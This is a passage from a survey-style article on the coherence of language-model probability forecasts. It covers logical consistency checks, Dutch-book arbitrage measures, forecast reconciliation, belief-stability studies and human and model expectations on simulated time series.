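| And-or | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

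More than half the time, o1-mini's probabilities for an event and its opposite were at least as inconsistent as 0.6 and 0.5. It did best on the "consequence" and "and" checks, probably because these only set limits on the probabilities, and many pairs of unrelated guesses happen to fall within them.

### What the correlations can show

If consistency predicted accuracy, we could rank forecasters on questions about 2028 without waiting until 2028. The conditional check looks promising, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check does not, because its correlation is positive for some sets of questions and negative for others.

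The sample is very small, though, with at most 14 forecasters left after the researchers excluded those that did worse than answering 50% to everything. If there were 14 independent forecasters, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlation on the conditional check would be about 0.76 to 0.97 for the forecasting sites and 0.29 to 0.90 for the news questions. On the negation check they would be 0.10 to 0.86 and −0.75 to 0.21, so a weak positive correlation would fit both results. The true uncertainty is larger because the same model often appears twice, with and without written reasoning.

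A correlation across models could also arise just because newer and larger models are better at most things. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 on the forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions. The average betting violation correlated only slightly more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.62 and 0.49, though the frequentist measure reached 0.85 and 0.66.

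I suspect part of the correlation comes from hedging towards 50%. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten checks exactly. It fails "but", because 0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5, and both conditional checks, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. On the news questions, these three checks also correlate best with accuracy. GPT-4o mini failed them 75 to 88% of the time there, and the other seven 10 to 43% of the time. A forecaster that leans too far towards 50% would have a poor Brier score and fail these three checks, whether or not it had a good model of the world.

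A forecaster that leans only partly toward 50% can also pass the negation check and fail the "but" check. Suppose each answer is a weighted average of the forecaster's real estimate, with weight 0.8, and 50%, with weight 0.2. If its real estimates are 0.3 for $P$, 0.2 for "$Q$ but not $P$" and 0.5 for "$P$ or $Q$", it answers 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two answers add up to 0.60 instead of 0.50, so it fails the "but" check. Its answers for $P$ and the opposite of $P$ are 0.34 and 0.66, which add up to 1, so it passes negation.

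Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, explain incoherence similarly, using a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. According to the theory, people call a few examples to mind, count how many fit, and combine the count with a prior expectation, which they apply anew in each judgment. When language models were asked the same question repeatedly, their answers varied most for events of middling probability and least for events they considered nearly certain or nearly impossible, which is one of the patterns the theory predicts. This is only modest support, because probabilities near 0 or 1 have less room to vary under almost any theory.

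### Newer models

Language models now pass the simplest checks much more easily. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, found that most models gave consistent forecasts for betting markets in which one outcome rules out or includes another. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models in October 2026 and found that their probabilities for a full set of alternatives typically added up to within 0.02 of 1.

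The main test in that study is a version of expected evidence in which the model must infer an unstated fact. In one item, several news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. In separate calls, the model gives the probability of closure, the probability that one of the sources is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers satisfy 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

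On average, GPT-6.1 Sol came within 1.5 percentage points of agreement and Claude Opus 5.5 within 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, was the worst of the seven, with an average gap equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50%. Models that reasoned longer were no more consistent.

Potash also asked some items in three different wordings, to separate chance variation from real conflicts between answers. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording while Gemini's tended to persist. Averaging several answers would therefore help GLM more than Gemini, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure the two differ. Where gaps persisted, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its other answers implied, while Gemini's tended to be lower. This counts against any single explanation for all models, such as a general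 lean towards 50%.

Within each of the seven models, larger gaps tended to occur with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Looking within each model avoids the problem of comparing different models. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, however, because two estimates of the same probability can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the truth.

Some items concerned interventions, such as what would happen to a battery if somebody charged it slowly, whatever production line it came from. The models were given a table of counts and nearly always answered consistently. On one item, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 both ignored the production line and gave the success rate among batteries that happened to get the treatment, although they had every figure needed for the right answer. These items are closer to exercises than to forecasts because the prompt contains all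 the relevant evidence, whereas an economic forecaster has to supply most of the model itself.

### Betting a forecaster against itself

Logical checks might help correct conflicting answers as well as detect them. Fluri and colleagues tried this by prompting GPT-4 to write down the opposite question first and then answer both together. Large negation failures fell from 11% to 3%, but failures rose from 13% to 17% on paraphrases and from 59% to 69% on Bayes' rule.

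Paleka and colleagues built a more systematic version, the *ArbitrageForecaster*, which works as follows:

1. Take a question and generate related questions for one of the ten checks.
2. Get the original forecaster's probability for each.
3. Find the consistent probabilities that a bettor would move the prices to, and give the one for the original question as the new forecast.

The new forecaster can still contradict itself. Suppose the original gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The new one averages each answer with the answer to the next paraphrase, so it gives about 0.55 to the question and 0.65 to the first paraphrase. Repeating the procedure on its own output brings the answers closer together, but the cost rises steeply with each round. A single forecast from GPT-4o mini with all ten checks and four rounds would cost about $2,500,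 so the researchers tried only a few checks. The table shows their results on the news questions after four rounds.

| Forecaster | Negation failures | "And" failures | Conditional failures | Average violation, all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 43% | 20% | 88% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Corrected on negation | 9% | 65% | 96% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Corrected on paraphrase | 44% | 12% | 95% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
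| Corrected on expected evidence | 53% | 5% | 87% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The negation correction made the forecasts for a question and its opposite consistent, but it made the forecaster worse overall, possibly because the model handles the opposites of complicated questions badly. For example, if the model gives 0.1 to "both $P$ and $Q$" and only 0.4 to "not both", the correction raises the first forecast to about 0.29, which may be higher than the model's probability for $P$ alone.

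The researchers conclude that correcting forecasts to satisfy one check doesn't reliably improve their accuracy or their results on the other checks. In the last row, the average violation did fall on all ten checks, and the Brier score fell by 6%. But this version also combines many more answers from the model, and averaging alone tends to reduce errors.

### Reconciling forecasts after the fact

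Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to repair GPT-5.1's forecasts for 1,587 ForecastBench questions. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its opposite, a chain of broader and narrower versions and, where possible, a full set of alternatives. The resulting groups averaged about seven questions, including the original. The researchers checked 150 of the groups by hand and found no logical errors.

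GPT-5.1's forecasts depended on how a question was phrased. Their Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites, although each pair concerned the same event. For questions drawn from databases, the sum of the probabilities across a full set of alternatives differed from 1 by about 0.57 (root mean square).

Averaging ten runs for each question cut GPT-5.1's squared error by 76% on opposites but by only 21% on sets of alternatives. If the runs are independent, variation between them caused about 85% of the error on opposites and only a quarter of the error on sets of alternatives. GPT-5.1's probabilities for the alternatives would still be far from adding up to 1 after averaging any number of runs.

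The most direct repair is *projection*, which replaces the forecasts with the closest set of numbers that satisfies every constraint. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 probability of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 probability of winning by at least 5%, projection changes both to 0.45. Projection removed every measured violation and reduced the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%.

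This small gain in accuracy is almost mathematically certain. The actual outcomes, written as zeros and ones, always satisfy the constraints too, so moving the forecasts to the nearest point that satisfies them can never increase their total squared distance to the outcomes, as when 0.9 and 0.2 became 0.85 and 0.15. An individual forecast can still get worse, because the guarantee applies only to the total.

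The researchers also trained a smaller language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to reconcile the forecasts. Its input is all the questions in a group, with GPT-5.1's probability and reasoning for each. The training rewards accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations for opposites and alternatives | Change in violations for chains |
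|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to satisfy the constraints | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained reconciler without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained reconciler that sees ten runs of one question and no related ones | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

Without GPT-5.1's reasoning, the reconciler was still about as consistent, but its accuracy gain fell to 2.7%, roughly what projection achieves without training. So most of the gain must come from the evidence in the reasoning. The related questions seem to add little, because a reconciler that never saw them improved the Brier score almost as much as the full reconciler did, and the difference is not statistically significant. The difference in accuracy between the full reconciler and a plain average of ten runs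 is not significant either.

The second row is perhaps the most instructive for anyone looking for a world model. GPT-5.1 received all the questions in a group, its own earlier forecasts and a list of the constraints. Its revised forecasts satisfied every constraint but were slightly less accurate than the earlier ones.

A developer can therefore make a set of answers consistent afterwards. Projection requires no knowledge of elections or inflation and would work just as well on random numbers. Passing these checks is weak evidence that one model of the world produced the answers, and very weak if software compared the answers before the tester saw them. A pass is more informative if the tester asks each question in a separate session and also rules out simple rules such as always answering 50%.

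### Does training for accuracy improve consistency?

A forecaster whose probabilities were all correct would also be perfectly coherent, so training for accuracy might also improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions written from news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus. The reward depended on whether each answer was right and how well the model's stated confidence matched that result. They then ran the ten checks on questions about events up to 2028.

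In the paper's table of all ten checks, the average betting violation fell by 15% and the average frequentist violation by 4%, but the main text gives improvements of 44% and 19%. On individual checks, betting violations fell by 75% for "and" and 67% for "consequence", hardly changed for the double conditional, and rose by 46% for negation. A model that had moved towards a single probability distribution should not have become so much worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1.

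Other researchers have trained models directly for consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites Betz and Richardson, whose models became more coherent by training on their own output, and Kim and colleagues, who reduced violations of a rule related to iterated expectations. Andrews would add a penalty for incoherence to training but warns that it can't replace other training signals, because perfectly coherent beliefs can still be terrible.

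The reconciler that was given ten runs of one question and no related questions provides better evidence that accuracy training helps. Its training rewarded accuracy and agreement between runs of the same question, but not consistency between different questions. It nevertheless cut the squared error on sets of alternatives by 57%, compared with 21% for a plain average of ten runs. The probabilities in those sets still had totals about 0.3 away from 1.

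## Measuring incoherence by guaranteed betting profit

A forecaster can pass every check on pairs of answers and still contradict itself over a larger set. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win an election. A forecaster gives 50% to each of three statements: the winner is A or B, the winner is B or C, and the winner is A or C. Any two of these answers are consistent, but the three together are not. Exactly two of the statements will be true whoever wins, so the three probabilities should add up to 2, but they add up to 1.5.

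*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures the coherence of a whole set of answers by the arbitrage profit per unit staked. A *Dutch book* is a combination of bets that guarantees such a profit. In the election example, a bettor who stakes a third of a unit on each statement pays 0.5 and collects two-thirds, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.17.

### Why the profit is also a distance

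The measure rests on a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. For any finite list of events, the stated probabilities fit at least one probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Andrews emphasizes the "if" half, that some distribution fits all the answers when no Dutch book exists. In that case, no further test of the same answers could find them incoherent.

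The calculation starts from events $E_1, \dots, E_n$ and the forecaster's probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. The events divide the possible outcomes into *atoms*, the finest outcomes that the events can tell apart. An *incidence matrix* $M$ records which atoms make which events true, with $M_{ij} = 1$ if atom $j$ makes event $i$ true and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor then chooses a stake $b_i$ on each event:

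$$\text{profit} = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_{i} b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

A positive stake means buying a contract that costs $p_i$ and pays 1 if the event happens, and a negative stake means selling one. The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and maximizing it over all allowed bets gives the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. This is a *linear program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

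In Andrews and Sarkar's worked example, a language model forecasts a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gives a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but come to only 0.7833. The bettor buys the two cheap contracts and sells the expensive one:

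| Bet of one unit | Return from −1 to 0 | Return from 0 to 1 | Any other return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "−1 to 0" at 0.4000 | +0.6000 | −0.4000 | −0.4000 |
| Buy "0 to 1" at 0.3833 | −0.3833 | +0.6167 | −0.3833 |
| Sell "−1 to 1" at 0.8167 | −0.1833 | −0.1833 | +0.8167 |
| Total | +0.0334 | +0.0334 | +0.0334 |

The three bets total three units, so the profit per unit staked is 0.0334 / 3, or about 0.011.

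The same number also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent, where distance is the largest change to any one probability. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 makes them coherent, and no smaller change would.

To see why the two numbers must match, suppose any coherent forecast $q$ is right. The bettor's average profit is then $\sum_i b_i(q_i - p_i)$, which can't exceed the largest gap between $q_i$ and $p_i$ because the stakes total at most 1. A guaranteed profit can't exceed an average profit, so it can't exceed the distance to any coherent forecast, including the nearest. By the *minimax theorem*, the bettor does equally well betting before or after an opponent picks the coherent forecast that hurts the bettor most. A bettor who goes second puts the whole stake on the event with the largest gap, so the opponent's best choice is the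 nearest coherent forecast. The bettor can therefore guarantee a profit equal to the distance to that forecast.

This scale differs from the logarithmic one that Paleka and colleagues use for their ten checks. Here, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for an event and its opposite allow a guaranteed profit of 0.05 per unit staked, and so do probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01. The second pair scores much worse on the logarithmic scale.

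### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and picked two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 "stock-days". In each prompt, they listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, then asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in some range. Four basic ranges (below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above) can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked each question in a separate session.

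The study collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. About 95% of them came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which the researchers questioned under many conditions. They chose it partly because it was released just before the sample period, which limits lookahead bias, and partly because early trials suggested it was especially coherent. It was the most coherent of the 15, so the results of the prompt experiments reflect an unusually good case.

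GPT-OSS-120B left an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding could account for no more than 0.00005. At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2 left a profit of 0.199, so its answers were nearly as incoherent as answering 50% to all 14 questions, which would leave 0.25.

Average Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while guaranteed profits differed by a factor of almost 100. The two rankings were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

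This correlation may depend heavily on the subject, because daily stock returns are almost unpredictable. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that curve would score about 0.20. Forecasters would do worse mainly by giving probabilities that differ from the usual frequencies, and a model whose deviations vary from question to question will also be incoherent. The correlation could be weaker for inflation or unemployment, where forecasters can differ in what they know.

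A forecaster can be incoherent even when its individual answers are well calibrated. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives the example of a forecaster who always knows whether an event will happen and gives it a probability of 0 or 1, but always gives its opposite a probability of 0.5. If the event happens half the time, both sets of answers match the actual frequencies. Yet each pair of answers adds up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, so a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.25 per unit staked.

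Nobody is actually betting against these models, so it is unclear how much a given guaranteed profit matters in practice. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) studies a related failure, in which a model's current forecast differs from the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing new data. The researchers used models to choose which data to collect next. A model's incoherence indicated how easily its choices changed when the researchers switched between formulas that should have been equivalent, but how much those changes worsened the results depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

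### Linked questions and stray remarks

Incoherence rose when questions connected two stocks. Andrews and Sarkar first calculated the profit from questions about each stock alone, then added questions such as whether both would fall sharply on the same day. These raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than the baseline profit for GPT-OSS-120B. Questions that connected two or more days had a similar effect.

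Adding questions cannot reduce the guaranteed profit, because the bettor can ignore them. The researchers therefore also compared sets of the same size. Each set had four questions about the first stock's range and four about combinations of both stocks' ranges. In the "linked" sets, the four combinations divided a single range of the first stock, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, each combination belonged to a different range, so no such sum applied. The profit was 0.0010 higher for linked sets than for dispersed sets with two stocks, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison with two days. Some of this increase arises because linked sets have an additional equation that the same errors can violate.

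The wording of the prompt mattered as well, even when the 14 events stayed the same:

| Change from the baseline | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Add a count of past returns in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count past returns, then apply judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
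| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

The worked example suggests why the counts helped. Its three probabilities are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt lists 60 returns. GPT-OSS-120B seems to have counted the returns in each range and got totals that don't match, since 24 and 23 make 47, not 49. If it usually answers this way, much of its incoherence comes from arithmetic errors in one simple method. When the prompt includes a headline, counting is no longer enough, and to stay coherent the model has to make the same adjustment in 14 separate sessions.

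In another experiment, the prompt included a note from the person requesting the forecast. Several notes raised incoherence significantly, including one about having coffee that morning and one about a phone's battery being at 70%. A note in which the person gave a gut feeling of around 70% for the probability was among the most harmful. Some notes raised the profit roughly tenfold.

A small shift in the answers can produce an increase of that size. If a coherent forecaster moves every answer a twentieth of the way towards 70%, the probabilities of the four basic ranges add up to 1.09 instead of 1, and the bettor can guarantee about 0.02. The gut-feeling note is also somewhat relevant to the questions. Because it appears with every one, the requester gives an event a 70% chance in one session and its opposite a 70% chance in another. A forecaster who gives the requester's opinion any weight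 therefore has different information in each session. The coffee note provides better evidence of a fault in the model because it has no bearing on any of the events.

### Separate answers and answers given together

The guaranteed profit was near zero when GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions together. This is the most informative result about whether its forecasts come from one coherent model. GPT-OSS-120B can produce probabilities that fit one distribution, but it doesn't reliably do so when it answers each question alone.

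Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions from ForecastBench. They tested three models on 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules of probability. When they asked the questions in separate chats, the models' answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B's in one of the 30. The researchers conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but lack a "persistent common representation" to draw on in separate conversations.

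This seems right if it means that a model doesn't look up each answer in one stored table of probabilities. It works out its answers anew in each session, and they may not match. But coherence within one chat is not evidence of a hidden distribution that separate chats fail to reach. A model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one fit them without becoming more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 the constraints, it made its answers fit but did not become more accurate. The pairs in the table also support this, since seeing two questions at once helped when they were opposites, where the arithmetic is obvious, and hurt when the relation was looser.

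Random variation could also make separate answers disagree. Andrews and Sarkar doubt this is the main cause for GPT-OSS-120B because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs reduced the profit only modestly.

That evidence rules out small random errors in every answer, but not rare slips. Five percent of the baseline's 1,400 questions is 70. If a model miscounts by one day on one question, a bettor can guarantee a profit of 1/120, or about 0.008, on that stock-day, which is four times the average. Averaging answers across runs doesn't help much with such slips either. If the error occurs in one run out of five, averaging the answers makes it a fifth as large, so the profit is the same as the average of the five runs' separate profits.

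Results from other models are better evidence that noise is not the main cause. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. In separate requests, they asked whether a label applied to a passage and whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what variation between repeated requests would produce. Jev's probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which applied, added up to 1.14 on average. Variation between runs also caused only a small part of GPT-5.1's errors on full sets of alternatives.

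### Predicting answers from one hidden belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a different test and reach a more favourable conclusion. They test whether a single number, which they interpret as a model's degree of belief in an event, can account for its answers to many questions about that event.

The cases come from three areas. A model judges whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, or which of two versions of a social science experiment produces the higher average result. Each area has 500 cases, and each case has 16 prompts. Three ask how likely the event is, and the other 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

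Let $z$ be the hidden belief, between 0 and 1. For each decision $j$, the researchers assume that

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimate $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ from one set of cases. For each new case, they infer $z$ from the three likelihood answers and use it to predict the 13 decisions, or they infer it from the decisions and predict the likelihood answers.

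For the most capable of the nine models, these predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not improve them. For the best models, the stated probability alone provided more than 90% of the predictive power.

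Stronger models were also less sensitive to how the researchers presented a decision. Suppose researchers tell a model to screen a patient if the chance of disease is at least 20%, offer it a bet that wins four points or loses one, or tell it that missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test. A forecaster who maximises the average payoff should use the same 20% threshold in all three cases. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet, but the strongest models' thresholds varied little.

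These results are compatible with Andrews and Sarkar's because Smolin and Wilder vary how they ask about a single event, while Andrews and Sarkar ask the same way about many related events. For example, a model might act consistently on a 60% belief that a patient has kidney disease and, in other sessions, on a 50% belief that the patient does not. Each belief would predict the decisions related to it well, but a bettor could still profit because the two probabilities add up to 110%.

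The predictions also depend heavily on differences between cases. An elderly patient with diabetes is at greater risk than a healthy young one, and any model whose forecasts reflect this will rank the two patients the same way in most of its answers. High scores therefore show that the answers respond to the same evidence in similar ways, but not that the probabilities of different events come from one distribution.

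Small models often fail even this kind of test. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models with at most 12 billion parameters. They first asked for the probability of an event, then presented the same evidence with a decision and its payoffs. The models changed their probabilities when payoffs appeared, and chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. Training each model further on its own original probabilities, paired with the actions that followed from them, made the models substantially more consistent. Some of the improvement carried over to subjects outside the training data.

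One of Smolin and Wilder's experiments helps explain why separate sessions disagree. They had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So a model may hold a fairly stable belief within a session but form a different one in the next, even with an identical prompt.

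### Whether coherence amounts to understanding

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses the betting test to define understanding. A model understands a set of words to degree $(k, \varepsilon)$ if nobody can guarantee a profit above $\varepsilon$ by combining bets on at most $k$ logically related statements that use those words. The definition allows for degrees because checking complete coherence becomes impractical as the number of statements grows. By this standard, the small model Qwen2.5-7B understood "capital of", where the typical profit was 0.000, but not "higher than" for mountains, where it was 0.43.

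Dragonevskiy also proposes an explanation for why answers conflict across sessions. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who always predicts a recession and half from one who always denies it. The first author writes formally 60% of the time and the second 40%. A network that predicts this text perfectly should answer 60% to a formal question about a recession and 40% to an informal one. Each answer correctly predicts the text, but someone who buys a contract paying 1 in a recession for 0.4 and sells the same contract for 0.6 gains 0.2 whether or not a recession occurs. More text or a larger network would not remove the conflict, because training never compares answers across styles. The argument applies to a network that only imitates text. Developers train current models further to act as assistants, which may reduce the problem or add new ones.

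Dragonevskiy acknowledges a weakness in the definition, which is that a consistent believer in a flat earth satisfies it. Andrews and Sarkar also warn that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150% is perfectly coherent. In their own test, a forecaster who was always certain of one of the four ranges would give a bettor no guaranteed profit, but on days when it picked the wrong range it would be completely wrong on 8 of the 14 questions. Even if it picked the right range 40% of the time, its Brier score would be about 0.34, far worse than that of any model in the study.

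Training for coherence alone can produce forecasters that are coherent but inaccurate. When Dragonevskiy penalised a small model for the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from its forecasts, contradictions between statements and their negations almost disappeared, but two of the four training runs did no better than chance on questions that required combining several facts stated in the prompt. The failed runs moved either towards 50% on everything or towards extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. Adding a penalty for wrong answers on known facts prevented most of these failures.

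Other researchers set a less demanding standard. Smolin and Wilder start from *interpretationism*, the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its behaviour well enough. They point out that people also violate the rules of probability, yet few would conclude that people have no beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates beliefs from models' internal activity and finds that these estimated beliefs are rarely exactly coherent but usually need only modest adjustments to become so.

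Andrews and Sarkar make no claim about understanding, and they note that a model's responses may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. Their results are a problem for anyone who wants to define understanding as coherence. By that definition, GPT-OSS-120B would understand the 14 stock events almost perfectly when it sees all the questions together, less well when it sees them one at a time, and much less well if the person asking mentions a gut feeling.

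## Language models forecasting simulated time series

Betting tests show whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with one another, but not how persistent the forecaster thinks inflation is. One way to find out is to have it forecast a simulated series. The researcher then knows the true law of motion and everything the forecaster has seen of the series, and a language model can't have memorized the values that come next.

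### People forecasting a made-up series

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations* (published in a journal in 2023), recruited 207 people online for an experiment of this kind. Each person saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next two. The next value then appeared on the chart, and the person forecast again, for 40 rounds in all. More accurate forecasts earned more money. The series followed

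$$x_{t+1} = \rho\,x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

where $\rho$ is the persistence and the shocks $\varepsilon$ have a standard deviation of 20. The researchers gave each person a series with one of six values of $\rho$. At 0, each value is a fresh draw around a mean of zero, and at 1 the best forecast is always the latest value. They told people only that the process was stable and random.

To estimate the persistence that people perceive, the researchers regressed the forecasts on the latest value:

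$$F_t x_{t+1} = c + \hat{\rho}\,x_t + \text{error}$$

Here $F_t x_{t+1}$ is the forecast of $x_{t+1}$ made at time $t$. If people forecast 17 on average when the latest value is 20, and −17 when it is −20, then $\hat{\rho}$ is 0.85. This coefficient is the one-variable version of the perceived law of motion $\hat{A}$. It is easier to estimate than $\hat{A}$ was in Hou and Wang's study because everyone sees $x_t$ exactly, with no noisy news to allow for.

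| True persistence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived persistence | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

People overreacted to the latest value, especially when the series was not very persistent. Even when successive values were unrelated, they expected 45% of the latest one to carry over. In another experiment, the researchers gave half of a group of MIT computer science and engineering students the form of the equation but not its numbers. Those students overreacted about as much as the others.

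Afrouzi and colleagues suggest that people judge the long-run mean partly from the latest value. In support of this, drawing a line at zero on the chart weakened the link between the latest value and the next forecast error by about two-thirds.

### Errors and revisions

Outside the laboratory, researchers know neither the true process nor what a forecaster has seen. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) got round this by using forecast revisions as a measure of the news that forecasters received. Their regression asks whether revisions predict errors:

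$$x_{t+h} - F_t x_{t+h} = a + b\,(F_t x_{t+h} - F_{t-1} x_{t+h}) + \text{noise}$$

Suppose a forecaster predicts in March that inflation will be 2% at the end of the year, and in June raises the forecast to 3%. If inflation averages 3.5% after revisions like this one, the average error is 0.5 points for a 1-point revision, so the slope $b$ is 0.5. The forecaster underreacted and should have raised the forecast by 1.5 points. If inflation averages 2.6% instead, $b$ is −0.4 and the forecaster overreacted. A forecaster who makes the best use of the news has a slope of zero.

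The consensus (the average forecast) can have a positive slope even when no individual underreacts. Suppose inflation will be 1 point higher than everyone thought, and each forecaster gets a private hint that contains as much noise as information. Each sensibly revises by half of what the hint suggests. The noise cancels out in the average, which rises by 0.5 points and is still 0.5 points too low, so the consensus slope is 1. The slope for individuals is zero, because over many forecasts each person's revisions are neither too large nor too small on average.

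Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on individual professionals' forecasts. According to Afrouzi and colleagues' summary, the slopes were mostly negative across 22 economic and financial series, and more so for the less persistent ones. Individuals can overreact while the consensus underreacts. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, likewise conclude that the evidence favours a mix of scattered, noisy information and too much extrapolation.

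The individual version is usually right for a language model, because repeated answers to one prompt are all based on the same information. The consensus version applies if the researcher averages answers to prompts that contain different news.

Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, was early in applying such regressions to language models. Bybee gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 headlines from the *Wall Street Journal*, 300 for each month from 1984 to 2021, and asked whether each piece of news would raise or lower inflation, output and other series. Bybee then regressed professional forecasters' errors on the balance of "increase" and "decrease" answers, instead of on the usual forecast revisions. When more of GPT-3.5's answers were "increase", outcomes tended to exceed the professionals' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.14 across all series. This fits the usual finding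 that the consensus underreacts. The regression doesn't test whether GPT-3.5 itself over- or underreacts, because it doesn't include GPT-3.5's own errors.

A model trained on text about the outcomes could produce the same correlation. Bybee checked for this with articles from after the training period, and GPT-3.5's answers still correlated with professionals' revisions. But this check covered only five quarters of professional forecasts, and it tested for correlation with the professionals' revisions, not with their errors. The main sample provides better evidence against this explanation, because actual outcomes explained almost none of the variation in GPT-3.5's answers once Bybee controlled for professionals' revisions.

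Researchers have since become more wary of such evidence. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) cite a growing literature on lookahead bias and remove company names and dates from their stock market prompts to limit it. Bybee's result may still be right, but testing on a simulated series avoids lookahead bias.

### Language models on the same task

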